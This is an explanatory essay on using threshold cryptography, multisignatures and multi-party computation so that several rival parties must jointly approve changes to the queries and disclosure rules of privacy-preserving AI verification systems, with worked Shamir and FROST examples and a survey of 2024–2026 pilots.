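# Threshold cryptography and multiparty consent for changing AI verification queries

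## Verification queries, disclosure rules and who can change them

A privacy-preserving AI verification system lets outsiders check particular facts about a developer's or a state's AI work without seeing the underlying data. For example, it might confirm that no training run in a data center used more than an agreed amount of computation, while the models, training data and code stay hidden. Threshold cryptography divides control of a cryptographic key among several parties, so that a minimum number of them must act together to use it. Combined, the two allow rival states, companies and civil-society bodies to share control over what the system checks and reveals, and any change needs their joint approval.

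Much of the interest in such systems comes from proposals for international agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules, and argues that states may refuse to restrain their own AI development if they cannot trust other states to do the same. Unrestricted inspection would give them that confidence, but it would also give inspectors the models, data and code that each side most wants to protect. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls this the bundling problem. For example, a driver's license shown to prove age also reveals the holder's height and eye color.

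### From protected data to a limited answer

To disclose one fact without revealing the rest, the data owner first commits to a fixed set of records, such as training logs or source code. A program that both sides have reviewed then reads those records inside protected hardware and outputs only a short answer. The hardware prevents the owner from altering the program and the other side from seeing the records.

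*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a working prototype in which a language model reads the owner's files and answers questions from an outside verifier. A fixed filter lets through only four replies: true, false, unsure or error. The data owner caps the number of questions per session, for instance at 40. Each reply carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a 40-question session can release at most 80 bits, too few to spell out a 256-bit encryption key, let alone a model's weights. Rowstron tried the prototype on the code behind 21 published computer-science papers, treating the code as private and asking, among other things, whether it implemented the system described in the paper. The prototype could tell the right code from mismatched code that Rowstron supplied as a control. It used a commercial language model outside the protected hardware, so the data owner had to trust that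 model's provider with some of the files.

A verification query is a question, written as code, that a verification system runs on protected data about AI work. For example, a query might add up the arithmetic operations in each logged training run and check whether any total exceeds 10^27. A disclosure rule sets which answers leave the system, in what detail and to whom. It might allow one yes-or-no answer every three months, sent to all parties, with no run or company named. A rule change adds, removes or alters a query or a disclosure rule. Even small edits count, such as lowering the limit to 10^26 or sending the answer weekly.

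Parties who distrust each other also need to know that the system follows its rules, and a few standard tools let them check.

A digital signature is a number that proves who approved a file. The signer computes it from the file and a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A signature on one file fails the check on any other, so nobody can reuse a party's approval of one query for a different query.

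A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash whatever the file's size. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and finding two files with the same hash should be infeasible, so a party can sign the hash of a query instead of its full text. Rowstron also applies hashes to the data. The owner commits to a hash of every file at the start, and the audit aborts if a file later fails to match. This shows that the records have not changed since the commitment, but not that they were accurate or complete to begin with.

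A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator and can prove which code it runs. A developer can load model weights into an enclave on a rented cloud server, and an evaluator can load test questions into the same enclave. Neither can read what the other loaded, and the cloud company can't read any of it.

Attestation proves which code an enclave is running. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the code it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A remote party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the code it reviewed. If they match, the enclave is running the reviewed code. The party has to judge whether the query in that code is reasonable when it reads the code.

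A designer can use these parts to make joint approval a technical requirement for changing queries. The enclave stores the parties' public keys and loads a new query only if its hash comes with enough valid signatures, or with a single threshold signature that only a large enough group of the parties can produce.

### Who may change the questions

Even if all of this works perfectly and only the answers leave the enclave, the guarantee covers only the queries now in force. Suppose one party can edit the number in the yes-or-no query about 10^27 operations. That party can ask whether any run exceeded 10^26, then try a higher or lower figure depending on the answer, halving the range each time. If the largest run is between 10^24 and 10^28 operations, ten one-bit answers reveal its size to within about 1 percent, without any failure of the cryptography.

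Rowstron discusses the same attack, in which a verifier extracts a secret one bit per question, and relies on the cap to contain it. But the cap is also a rule, and in that design the data owner sets it while the verifier writes the questions. This split is sensible when both want the audit to go ahead. It would work badly between rivals, since a data owner with something to hide could set the cap at one.

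Somebody has to be able to revise the queries, because a frozen set probably would not stay useful. The compute thresholds in existing law apply only to training. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design may take only 10^24 in another if the model samples repeatedly or reasons at greater length when in use. A system locked to a limit of 10^27 could keep truthfully reporting "no" while the runs worth knowing about fell below that limit. Baker and colleagues similarly note that confirming a model stayed under some number of operations leaves open whether that limit addresses the danger that prompted it.

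Bluemke and colleagues call this part of the problem flow governance. It is one of five parts of structured transparency, a framework that deals with who should be able to know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. Input privacy lets someone process data without reading it. Output privacy keeps a recipient from inferring the data from the answer. Input verification shows that the data came from the right source, and output verification shows that the computation ran as described. A system can satisfy the other four, they write, and still leave open "who holds the authority to modify the flow".

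They define flow governance as being in place when each party with a concern or standing in how others use the information has guarantees that the use will stay as intended. Their physical example is a safety-deposit box that needs several keys. Their main digital example is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute a result from inputs that stay secret from all of them. It can block an unauthorized use that a contract could only punish afterward. They also suggest that funding bodies, or groups that safeguard vulnerable populations, could share control over especially sensitive models, so that researchers get access only when several of them approve.

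Sharing control in this way also helps with what Bluemke and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. An institution that inspects everyone's data ends up knowing more than any of the parties it watches, so somebody has to watch the institution. If approval requires several bodies, none of them can redirect the system alone. The definition Bluemke and colleagues give still leaves open the political questions of which parties have standing and who defines the intended use.

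### Five keyholders and a proposed query

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose five keyholders govern a verification system. Each holds one of the cryptographic keys or key shares needed to approve a rule change. The keyholders are State A, State B, a bloc of smaller states, an association of AI developers, and a civil-society body. States A and B are rivals, and each has large data centers under the system. In every one of those data centers, the system runs a single query to check whether any training run there exceeded 10^27 operations. The disclosure rule permits only a yes or no answer.

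The figure is high by the standard of existing law. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, and that a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. The word "here" also limits the answer, because the system covers only certain data centers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden facilities is the first task to fail as the computation needed for a violation shrinks. They report that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

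One keyholder now proposes a second query, asking which runs used biological sequence data. The motive may be good, since a model trained on genetic or protein sequences might help someone design a pathogen. But while adding up operations requires only usage logs, finding biological data requires letting code read the training data itself. The query would also reveal more. Asking whether any run used such data needs a one-bit answer, while asking which runs did needs up to one bit per run. A state with 300 runs on record could therefore release 300 bits, and a rival could infer from the list where that state's biological research was heading. Someone would also have to define biological sequence data in code, and the definition could be so loose that it catches a chatbot trained on a few genetics papers, or so strict that it misses sequences stored in an unusual format.

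State A might support the query as a safeguard while State B treats it as espionage. The developers' association would worry about exposing drug-discovery projects, and the civil-society body might want the answers made public. The outcome depends on the threshold, written t-of-n, where t is how many of the n keyholders must approve. At 3-of-5, the query could pass even if State B and the developers both objected. At 5-of-5, either of them could veto it by withholding approval.

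### What exists in December 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have run a pilot in which several parties jointly approve changes to a standing set of verification queries. The tools for checking whole data centers are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, ranging from security features inside AI chips to whistleblower programs, and judge that it will probably remain possible to circumvent the layers built on chips and attached monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. They come close to joint approval of query changes when they suggest that, if a verification device can also enforce, several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for overseeing AI in use. Fifteen use technology already in commercial production, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that deploys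 the models itself, as State A and State B would.

More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how third parties can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap by the research group FAR.AI. On November 24, Chinese, American and other researchers published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They found that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry.

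Official commitments are much more limited. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must stay in the loop on major military AI decisions, but that neither side has explained how this will work. Within the United States, AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). This arrangement relies on contractors hired by the companies and involves no shared keys.

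The nearest working examples come from model testing, where two organizations approve a computation together. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports a 2024 trial by the nonprofit OpenMined with staff from the developer Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and the institute each published a mock version of their confidential material, so that a researcher could write test code without seeing the original. The researcher submitted the code along with policies on its inputs, its outputs and the conditions for running it. Both organizations reviewed and signed all of the code before it ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100, and only the researcher received the result. The public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests, so the trial put no real secrets at risk.

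Trials with real secrets followed in 2026, when Google DeepMind let outside evaluators test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model, inside enclaves. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute went first and Singapore's AI Safety Institute second, both using unreleased prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a procedure in which code runs only after both parties approve it. The parties also choose whether one or both of them will receive the result, so in effect they negotiate a small disclosure rule for each test.

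The five-keyholder case would require more than these tests did. In the tests, the approvers are a model's owner and its evaluator, who both want the test to happen, and they approve one computation at a time. No outside body holds a key, and no standing list of queries carries over to the next test. Even so, the participants spent most of the 2024 trial writing and approving the code. With everyone on a single call, the trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds.

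## How several parties produce one approval

An enclave can accept a new query based on either several separate signatures or one threshold signature. The keyholders make a threshold signature with a single shared private key, a number that none of them knows.

### Splitting a key into shares

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys, because every group of five must lack a key that all the others have. Five keyholders with a threshold of three could manage with 10 locks and 6 keys each, but the numbers grow exponentially with the size of the group, so Shamir replaced the locks with a polynomial.

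Two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and t points fix a polynomial of degree t − 1. To share a secret among five parties with a threshold of three, a dealer picks a random quadratic whose value at x = 0 is the secret. Each party receives the value at one other position. Suppose the secret is 5 and the dealer draws 3 and 2 as the random coefficients:

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x² (mod 17)

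"Mod 17" means taking the remainder after dividing by 17. At position 1 the value is 10. At position 2 it is 19, which leaves a remainder of 2. The five shares, 10, 2, 15, 15 and 2, go in that order to State A, State B, the bloc of smaller states, the developers' association and the civil-society body. The repeated values are not a problem, because each share belongs to a different position.

Any three parties can now recover the secret. Each multiplies its share by a coefficient that depends only on which positions are taking part, and they add the results. For positions 1, 2 and 3 the coefficients are:

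λ₁ = (2 × 3) / ((2 − 1)(3 − 1)) = 3

λ₂ = (1 × 3) / ((1 − 2)(3 − 2)) = −3

λ₃ = (1 × 2) / ((1 − 3)(2 − 3)) = 1

The sum is 3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 1 × 15 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. A different trio uses different coefficients but gets the same answer. For positions 2, 4 and 5, the coefficients are 9, 12 and 14, and the sum is 226, which also leaves a remainder of 5.

If only States A and B pool their shares, they can use the same formula to work out that the secret equals 30 − 6 + f(3), or 7 + f(3) mod 17, but they don't know f(3). A third share of 0 would make the secret 7, for example, and a third share of 10 would make it 0. Each of the 17 possible third shares gives a different secret, and the dealer was equally likely to draw any of the matching quadratics. The two states therefore learn nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have.

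The remainders are essential to keeping the secret from two states. In ordinary arithmetic, the first two shares would be 10 and 19. If the unknown coefficients are a and b, subtracting the first share from the second gives a + 3b = 9. The secret is then 10 − a − b = 1 + 2b, so the two states would learn that it is odd. Real systems work the same way but use an enormous prime in place of 17. For the widely used Ed25519 signatures, the prime is slightly larger than 2²⁵².

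### Creating the key without a dealer

The dealer in this example knows the whole secret. Ingemarsson and Simmons, of Linköping University and Sandia National Laboratories, called the existing schemes "autocratic" because all of them depended on one party or device that everyone trusted unconditionally. States A and B would struggle to find a party or device they both trusted that much.

Distributed key generation removes the need for a single dealer by having every keyholder act as a dealer. Each keyholder draws its own random quadratic, keeps the value at its own position and privately sends each other keyholder the value at that keyholder's position. Each keyholder then adds up the five values it holds. A sum of quadratics is another quadratic, so these totals are valid shares of a new secret, which is the sum of the five constant terms. If the constants were 4, 9, 1, 16 and 9, the key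 would be 39, or 5 mod 17. Nobody computes that sum, so the whole key never exists in one place.

A dishonest keyholder could send out values that don't lie on a single quadratic, leaving some of the others with useless shares. To prevent this, each party also publishes Feldman commitments, which are scrambled versions of its coefficients that others can check values against but can't reverse. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes the same procedure for a threshold version of ML-DSA, a US signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers.

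### Adding partial signatures together

The keyholders still need a way to sign without rebuilding the key. Shamir imagined company executives inserting magnetic cards into a signing device, which would assemble the key, sign a check and then destroy the key. Whoever controlled that device could sign anything while the key was inside it. Threshold signatures avoid this danger, and they are particularly easy to build from Schnorr signatures because the Schnorr signing equation is linear.

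With a single signer, a Schnorr signature works as follows. The private key is a number x, which has nothing to do with the x in the polynomial above. The public key is X = xB, where B is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying B by a number is easy, but working back from the result to the number should be infeasible. To sign a message, the signer draws a fresh random number r, called a nonce, and computes R = rB. Hashing R, the public key and the message together gives a number c, called the challenge. The signer then computes

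s = r + cx

and publishes R and s as the signature. Anyone can recompute c and check that sB = R + cX, which holds because both sides equal rB + cxB. The nonce masks the private key, since a reader who sees s but not r can't solve for x.

In this equation the two secrets, r and x, are only added together, and c is public. Shamir's scheme also writes the key as a sum, x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the shares. If each of the three signers contributes its own nonce, so that r = r₁ + r₂ + r₃, the signature splits into three parts:

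s = (r₁ + cλ₁x₁) + (r₂ + cλ₂x₂) + (r₃ + cλ₃x₃)

Each bracket contains only one keyholder's secrets, so each keyholder can compute its own bracket in private and publish the result. The three results add up to an ordinary signature.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose State A, State B and the bloc draw the nonces 6, 11 and 3, and the challenge is 7. State A computes 6 + 7 × 3 × 10 = 216, which is 12 mod 17. State B computes 11 − 7 × 3 × 2 = −31, which is 3 mod 17. The bloc computes 3 + 7 × 1 × 15 = 108, which is 6 mod 17. These add up to 21, or 4 mod 17. A single signer with the key 5 and the nonce 20 (6 + 11 + 3) would get the same result, since 20 + 7 × 5 = 55, which is also 4 mod 17.

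*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), published as RFC 9591, turns this arithmetic into a full specification. A coordinator picks at least t keyholders. In round one, each draws two nonces, multiplies both by B and sends the resulting points to the coordinator as commitments. In round two, the coordinator sends them the message and the complete list of commitments. Each keyholder checks both, computes its partial signature and returns it. The coordinator adds the partial signatures into one signature, checks it against the group's public key and publishes it. An enclave can verify this signature with the same software it would use for a single signer.

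The extra nonce protects against forgery. Before adding its two nonces together, each keyholder multiplies one of them by a binding factor, which is a hash of the group key, the message, the full list of commitments and the keyholder's position. Changing the message or any commitment changes the binding factors, so each partial signature is tied to one message and one set of signers. In earlier Schnorr-based designs, an attacker could combine material from several signing runs into a signature that nobody had agreed to.

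Keyholders must also delete their nonces after use. If a keyholder used the same pair of nonces in several runs, outsiders would have several equations with the same few unknowns and could solve them for that keyholder's share.

The coordinator learns no secrets and can't forge a signature, even with the help of t − 1 corrupt keyholders, but it can refuse to run the protocol. Connolly and colleagues explain that the keyholders can do without a coordinator by sending every message to one another. This seems worth the extra traffic when a rival would otherwise run the process.

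A signing run succeeds only if every keyholder chosen at the start finishes it. If one sends a bad partial signature, the others can identify the sender by checking each part separately. If one sends nothing, the protocol cannot identify it, so the surrounding software has to detect who failed to respond. The group can then try again with other members. Connolly and colleagues treat a refusal to take part as a denial-of-service attack and suggest removing the participant from future runs. That makes sense for a faulty server, but a state that withholds its partial signature may be using a veto it holds under the agreement, so the software would need a way to record a deliberate refusal.

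FROST2, a faster variant, gives up the guarantee that the keyholders who start a run are the ones who finish it, and Connolly and colleagues recommend against it. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of FROST2 that blocks known attacks with added checks on the first-round commitments. The paper proves that this version meets a stronger definition of security, including when the parties create the key without a dealer. This version is still about 64 to 79 percent faster than FROST when keyholders prepare their nonces in advance.

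### Naming the approvers or hiding them

A FROST signature looks the same whichever three keyholders made it, so it doesn't reveal to the enclave or the public who took part, though the participants know. Boneh and Komlo call this a private threshold signature in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*. It suits a company that splits a web server's key among several machines and doesn't want attackers to learn how many they would have to break into. They recommend an accountable scheme for a bank that needs three of five executives to authorize a transfer, since the bank will want to know who approved a fraudulent transfer.

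The simplest accountable scheme is a multisignature policy, in which each keyholder signs with its own key and the enclave checks the signatures against a list of public keys. Bitcoin has long supported this kind of policy. The drawback is that the approval grows with the number of signers. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, so three take 192.

For rival states, the multisignature policy is probably the better default. With only five keyholders, the separate signatures add a few hundred bytes, which makes no difference. The parties can skip the joint key ceremony, and each state can generate its key on hardware it built itself. A government can show its own legislature what it approved, and it can't later deny having approved a query that exposed someone else's data.

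Hiding who approved has advantages too. The civil-society body might vote more freely if State A couldn't prove how it had voted. A single public key also helps when the verifying device is hard to update, because members can join or leave without any change to the device. At 5-of-5, however, a threshold signature doesn't hide who approved, since a valid one proves that everybody signed.

The keyholders can't make a private scheme accountable by adding a list of approvers to the file they sign, because the signers could lie, as Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*. State B, the bloc and the developers' association could sign a file that names State A, the bloc and the civil-society body as the approvers, and the signature would still be valid.

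Better designs make the check depend on the list of signers. With BLS signatures, for example, several signatures on the same message can be merged into one, which the verifier checks against the combined public keys of the listed signers. If the list is false, the combined key is wrong and the check fails. Recording which three of five keyholders signed takes only four bits in principle, because there are ten possible trios.

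Boneh and Komlo also propose a hybrid called TAPS. The keyholders make an accountable signature, encrypt it, and attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted signature is valid without revealing it. The public learns only that enough keyholders approved. Anyone with a separate tracing key can decrypt the signature and see who signed. The rivals could split that key as well, so that four of them would have to agree before anyone could identify who approved a disputed query.

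This adds a second set of people to trust. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2024) criticizes TAPS for assuming that the tracer and the party combining the signatures are both honest, and proposes a decentralized version. Five keyholders who already distrust one another may find it easier to publish their names.

### How many can approve and how many can block

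Under a t-of-n rule, any t of the n keyholders can approve a change, whichever kind of signature the parties choose. The smallest group that can block a change has n − t + 1 keyholders, because their refusal leaves only t − 1, one too few to approve it.

| Rule | Keyholders needed to approve | Keyholders needed to block | Lost keys the group can survive | Stolen keys still too few to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
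| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The number of keyholders needed to approve a query and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1, which is 6 here, so each additional approval required reduces the number needed to block by one. At 3-of-5, State B and the developers' association can't stop the query on biological sequence data, even together. At 4-of-5, they can stop it only if both refuse, and at 5-of-5, either can stop it alone.

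Shamir wrote in 1979 that threshold schemes suit "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but warned that giving every member a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". To protect a stored key, he favored n = 2t − 1, where n is the number of keyholders and t is the number needed to act, which for five keyholders means 3-of-5. If two keys are lost, the other three keyholders can still act, and a thief who steals two keys can't.

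A lost key has the same effect as a permanent refusal, so if all five keyholders must sign, a fire in one vault could freeze the rules forever. If three signatures are enough, the same three that lower a compute limit could also authorize the release of every training log, unless the enclave's code rules out such changes. The numbers of keyholders needed to approve or block a change don't show how often a given keyholder's vote would be decisive, which measures of voting power try to estimate.

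Requiring everyone to approve has one large advantage, which can be seen in an older solution to a similar problem. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes work at Sandia on monitoring a treaty between two parties who each expect the other to cheat. A data-gathering system reports whether one party, the host, has violated the treaty. The other party, the monitor, worries that the host will alter the data, while the host worries that the monitor will fabricate a violation.

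Simmons's solution chains together two or more private authentication channels, one from each participant. Each participant has to trust only its own channel, because forging data without detection would take all the parties acting together. No party acting alone can undermine the others' confidence in the data. The parties don't have to keep any of the data secret from each other, so the host can see everything the system reports about it. An outside arbiter can also confirm that the data are authentic.

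Simmons called this a complete technical solution, developed over almost two decades. But he assumed that a suitable data-gathering system already existed and considered only tampering with its data, such as forgery, modification and retransmission. The scheme protects answers to questions that the parties have already agreed on.

The same guarantee for rule changes requires a 5-of-5 threshold. State A can then be sure that no query passes without its signature, even if the other four conspire. With a 3-of-5 threshold, it has to trust that no three of the others will combine against it. A party can rely on its own key alone only if it has a veto, and a 5-of-5 threshold gives every party one.

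### Weighted votes and compartments

A rule that only counts keyholders treats them as interchangeable, which States A and B might not accept. Simmons's *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* uses a more general idea, the concurrence scheme or access structure, which identifies each group able to recover a secret or start a controlled action. A group that can do this still can if it gains a member, so in practice the designer needs to list only the groups in which every member is needed.

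A threshold scheme can give some keyholders more authority by giving them more shares. In Shamir's example, a company requires three shares to sign a check. The president holds three shares, each vice-president holds two, and each executive holds one. The president can therefore sign alone, a vice-president needs one colleague, and three ordinary executives can sign together.

Suppose the verification system should require approval from both states plus any one of the other three keyholders. Giving each state three shares and the others one each, with a threshold of seven, enforces this rule. The two states and one other keyholder have exactly seven shares, the two states alone have six, and one state with all three others also has six. Either state can therefore block any change, while the other three can block one only if all of them refuse. Two shares per state and a threshold of five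 would not work, because one state and the three smaller keyholders would have five shares between them and could leave out the other state.

Some rules can't be written as weights. Suppose a change needs at least one state and at least two of three other parties. Give each state w shares and each other party one. One state and two others must be enough, so the threshold can be at most w + 2. Two states and one other must fall short, so 2w + 1 < w + 2, which means w < 1. The three others alone must also fall short, so 3 < w + 2, which means w > 1. No value of w satisfies both conditions, and varying the weights within each group doesn't help.

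Simmons, in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, developed sharing schemes with levels and compartments, and compartments solve this problem. For the rule above, a designer writes the key as the sum of two random numbers, gives each state a copy of the first, and splits the second among the other three keyholders with a 2-of-3 Shamir scheme. To require both states plus any one other keyholder, the designer writes the key as the sum of three numbers, gives each state a different one, and gives the other three keyholders each a copy of the last. A state could also divide its own number between two ministries, so that neither ministry could approve a change alone.

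Under a multisignature policy, the enclave already identifies each signer, so a line of code can check that both states and one other party have signed, without special mathematics. The parties can read and audit that line more easily than a pattern of shares. However, whoever can edit the code can also change the access structure.

### Refreshing shares and replacing members

Keyholders change over the life of an agreement, and attackers have time to compromise them one by one. Boneh, Partap and Rotem describe an attacker who compromises one keyholder a week. With a 3-of-5 threshold, that attacker could sign any rule change after three weeks. Shamir's paper already contains the defense, which is to replace the polynomial while keeping its constant term.

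In the running example, the group adds x + 3x² to the original quadratic. The added part equals zero at x = 0, so the key is still 5:

f(x) = 5 + 4x + 5x² (mod 17)

The shares change to 14, 16, 11, 16 and 14. The public key stays the same, so no enclave needs an update. Old and new shares can't be combined to recover the key. Someone holding the old shares from positions 1 and 2 and the new one from position 3 would compute 30 − 6 + 11 = 35, which reduces to 1 modulo 17 instead of the key, 5. No dealer has to know the key, because each keyholder can draw a random quadratic with a constant term of zero and send the others its values. If the group refreshes the shares every day, an attacker has to steal three on the same day.

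The keyholders can use the same method to add or replace members. To replace the civil-society body, the other four keyholders issue a new set of shares to themselves and the newcomer. To add a sixth keyholder, the group can instead compute one more point on the current polynomial. This changes the rule from 3-of-5 to 3-of-6, so blocking an approval takes four keyholders instead of three.

But a refresh doesn't destroy the old shares. In the example, anyone who combines the old shares 10, 2 and 15 with their coefficients still gets the key 5, and the enclaves still accept signatures made with it. Shamir noted that a departing executive's share is gone only if the executive makes it inaccessible even to himself. Boneh and colleagues show that the problem is inherent. While the public key stays the same, verifying a signature doesn't reveal when it was made, so an attacker who collected enough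 shares from one period can keep signing forever.

This matters most when the parties raise the threshold. Suppose they move from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 to give State B more protection, but keep the same public key. Any three keyholders who saved their old shares can still approve changes, and State B would have no way to prove that those shares had been deleted. A departing member could also sell its share. Farràs and Guiot (2025) present a scheme that could deter such sales, though not undo them, by tracing a device built from sold shares back to at least one of the sellers. The scheme works with any access structure.

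A multisignature policy handles departures more simply, because the group deletes the old member's public key from the list. But any change to the list requires an update to every enclave, so a thief who copies State A's private key can sign as State A until the update arrives.

Boneh and colleagues built the first accountable schemes that allow a refresh. In one design, the keyholders create new accountable keys in each period and jointly sign the new public key with a second key, which they share among themselves and can refresh. The enclaves need only the public half of that second key. However, signing with it takes all n keyholders, so any one of them can block the routine renewal of the keys, even if that member could not block a rule change alone.

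The only way to disable old shares completely is to create a new key and have every enclave reject the old one. In most designs, the old key would have to authorize its replacement. Until the last enclave switches over, three holders of old shares could authorize a different replacement key and take control of any enclave that receives that key first.

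## What the parties approve: a rule, a computation or a result

The five keyholders could sign a query once and let an enclave run it from then on. They could instead take part in every computation, open every result, or issue a key that allows only one function to be computed. The choice determines when a party can refuse and how much each approval permits. The example used here is a query that lists which of State B's 300 training runs used biological sequence data, with a threshold of 4-of-5 unless a scheme requires a different one.

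### Signing a rule once

One keyholder drafts the query and its disclosure rule as code, four keyholders sign the code's hash, and State B's enclave loads the code. The query then runs every three months and sends its list to the recipients named in the rule.

A keyholder can refuse only before the enclave loads the query. Suppose State B signs in January and starts a confidential vaccine project in May. The July list will include the project's runs, and State B cannot use its key to block the list. Removing the query is a rule change that takes four signatures, so any two keyholders can keep the query in force. If the code instead makes the query expire after four runs, renewing it takes four signatures, so any two keyholders can end it by refusing to sign. The parties could also let each keyholder cancel a query alone, but that would give every keyholder a veto over every query already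 in use.

Four colluding keyholders could sign a query that copies out State B's training data, unless the enclave's code rules it out.

This approach adds little computing overhead on suitable hardware. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that uses language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer questions about several parties' private records. Hashing a model at the start took about a minute, and hardware attestation added 0.07 to 0.13 percent overhead. The type of chip matters far more than either step. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured high overhead on Nvidia's H200 for short inputs and small batches, because moving data in and out of the protected chip takes time. The overhead shrank as inputs and batches grew. *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran AI safety tests in enclaves on general-purpose processors, which cost 21.7 times as much and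 took about 100 times as long as using a graphics chip.

### Taking part in every computation

With secure multi-party computation, the keyholders run the query together on data that only its owner can read. Suppose State B marks each run with a 1 if it used biological sequence data and a 0 if it didn't. It splits each mark into five random numbers and gives one to each keyholder. A 1 might become 4, 9, 2, 11 and 9, which add up to 35, or 1 mod 17. Someone who sees only four of these numbers learns nothing about the mark, because the fifth could be anything. To count the marked runs, each keyholder adds up its numbers for all 300 runs and publishes only the total. The five totals add up to the count, as long as the arithmetic uses a prime larger than 300.

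This count is only as honest as State B's marks. If the keyholders want to compute the marks from the training data, they also have to multiply hidden numbers, which is harder. To multiply u by v, they use three more hidden numbers prepared in advance: a random a, a random b, and their product ab. They publish d = u − a and e = v − b, which reveal nothing because nobody knows a or b. The answer is then

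uv = ab + db + ea + de

Since d and e are public, each keyholder can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. Additions need no messages between keyholders, but multiplications do, and a neural network that recognizes biological sequences may need billions of multiplications.

In this version, all five keyholders have to take part each time the query runs, so a party that changes its mind can block the next run by staying away. It can also delete its numbers, after which the others can't use the shared data at all.

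A party might also sabotage a run and hope to avoid being identified. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a framework for auditing machine-learning systems through multi-party computation. Arc requires protocols that let the participants identify whoever disrupts an audit. Letting outsiders identify the culprit too would add prohibitive overhead, so State A might know that State B had stopped the run but be unable to prove it to the public. Arc also checks that the parties submit the same data and model they used originally. It permits only a predefined list of audit functions, so the parties would still need a way to approve changes to that list.

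The protocol determines what colluding keyholders can learn. Some protocols stay secure even if four of the five keyholders collude, so the four learn only what they can infer from the result. Protocols that assume an honest majority are often much faster, but they let any three keyholders pool their shares and reconstruct the data.

The main drawback is speed. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers, each with one graphics chip, took about 3 seconds to process a 128-token passage with BERT-large, a small language model by current standards. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of AI services, reports about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Adding parties slows the computation further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the time for small neural networks from under a second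 to several seconds, even without network delays.

A narrower biological query is already practical. SecureDNA, a free service launched in 2022, checks orders for synthetic DNA against a secret list of hazards. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. The DNA manufacturer cuts an order into short overlapping sequences. In outline, it converts each one to a point P on an elliptic curve, multiplies P by a random number β, and sends βP to several key servers. Each server multiplies βP by its share of a secret key k and returns the result. The manufacturer uses Shamir's coefficients to combine the replies into kβP, then removes β to get kP. It looks up kP in a database of hazards that have been through the same process.

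Baum and colleagues illustrate this with five servers, three of which must help with every lookup. None of them sees the DNA sequence. The servers refresh their key shares regularly, for instance every two weeks. But three colluding servers could compute kP for every possible short sequence and use the results to decode both the orders and the hazard list.

If the five keyholders ran such servers, State B could submit its training data to be screened for known hazards. This is a narrower question than whether the data contained any biological sequences. The prototype's servers process 4,400 base pairs per second, so screening a trillion base pairs would take about seven years, but Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of hardware could screen several trillion base pairs a year.

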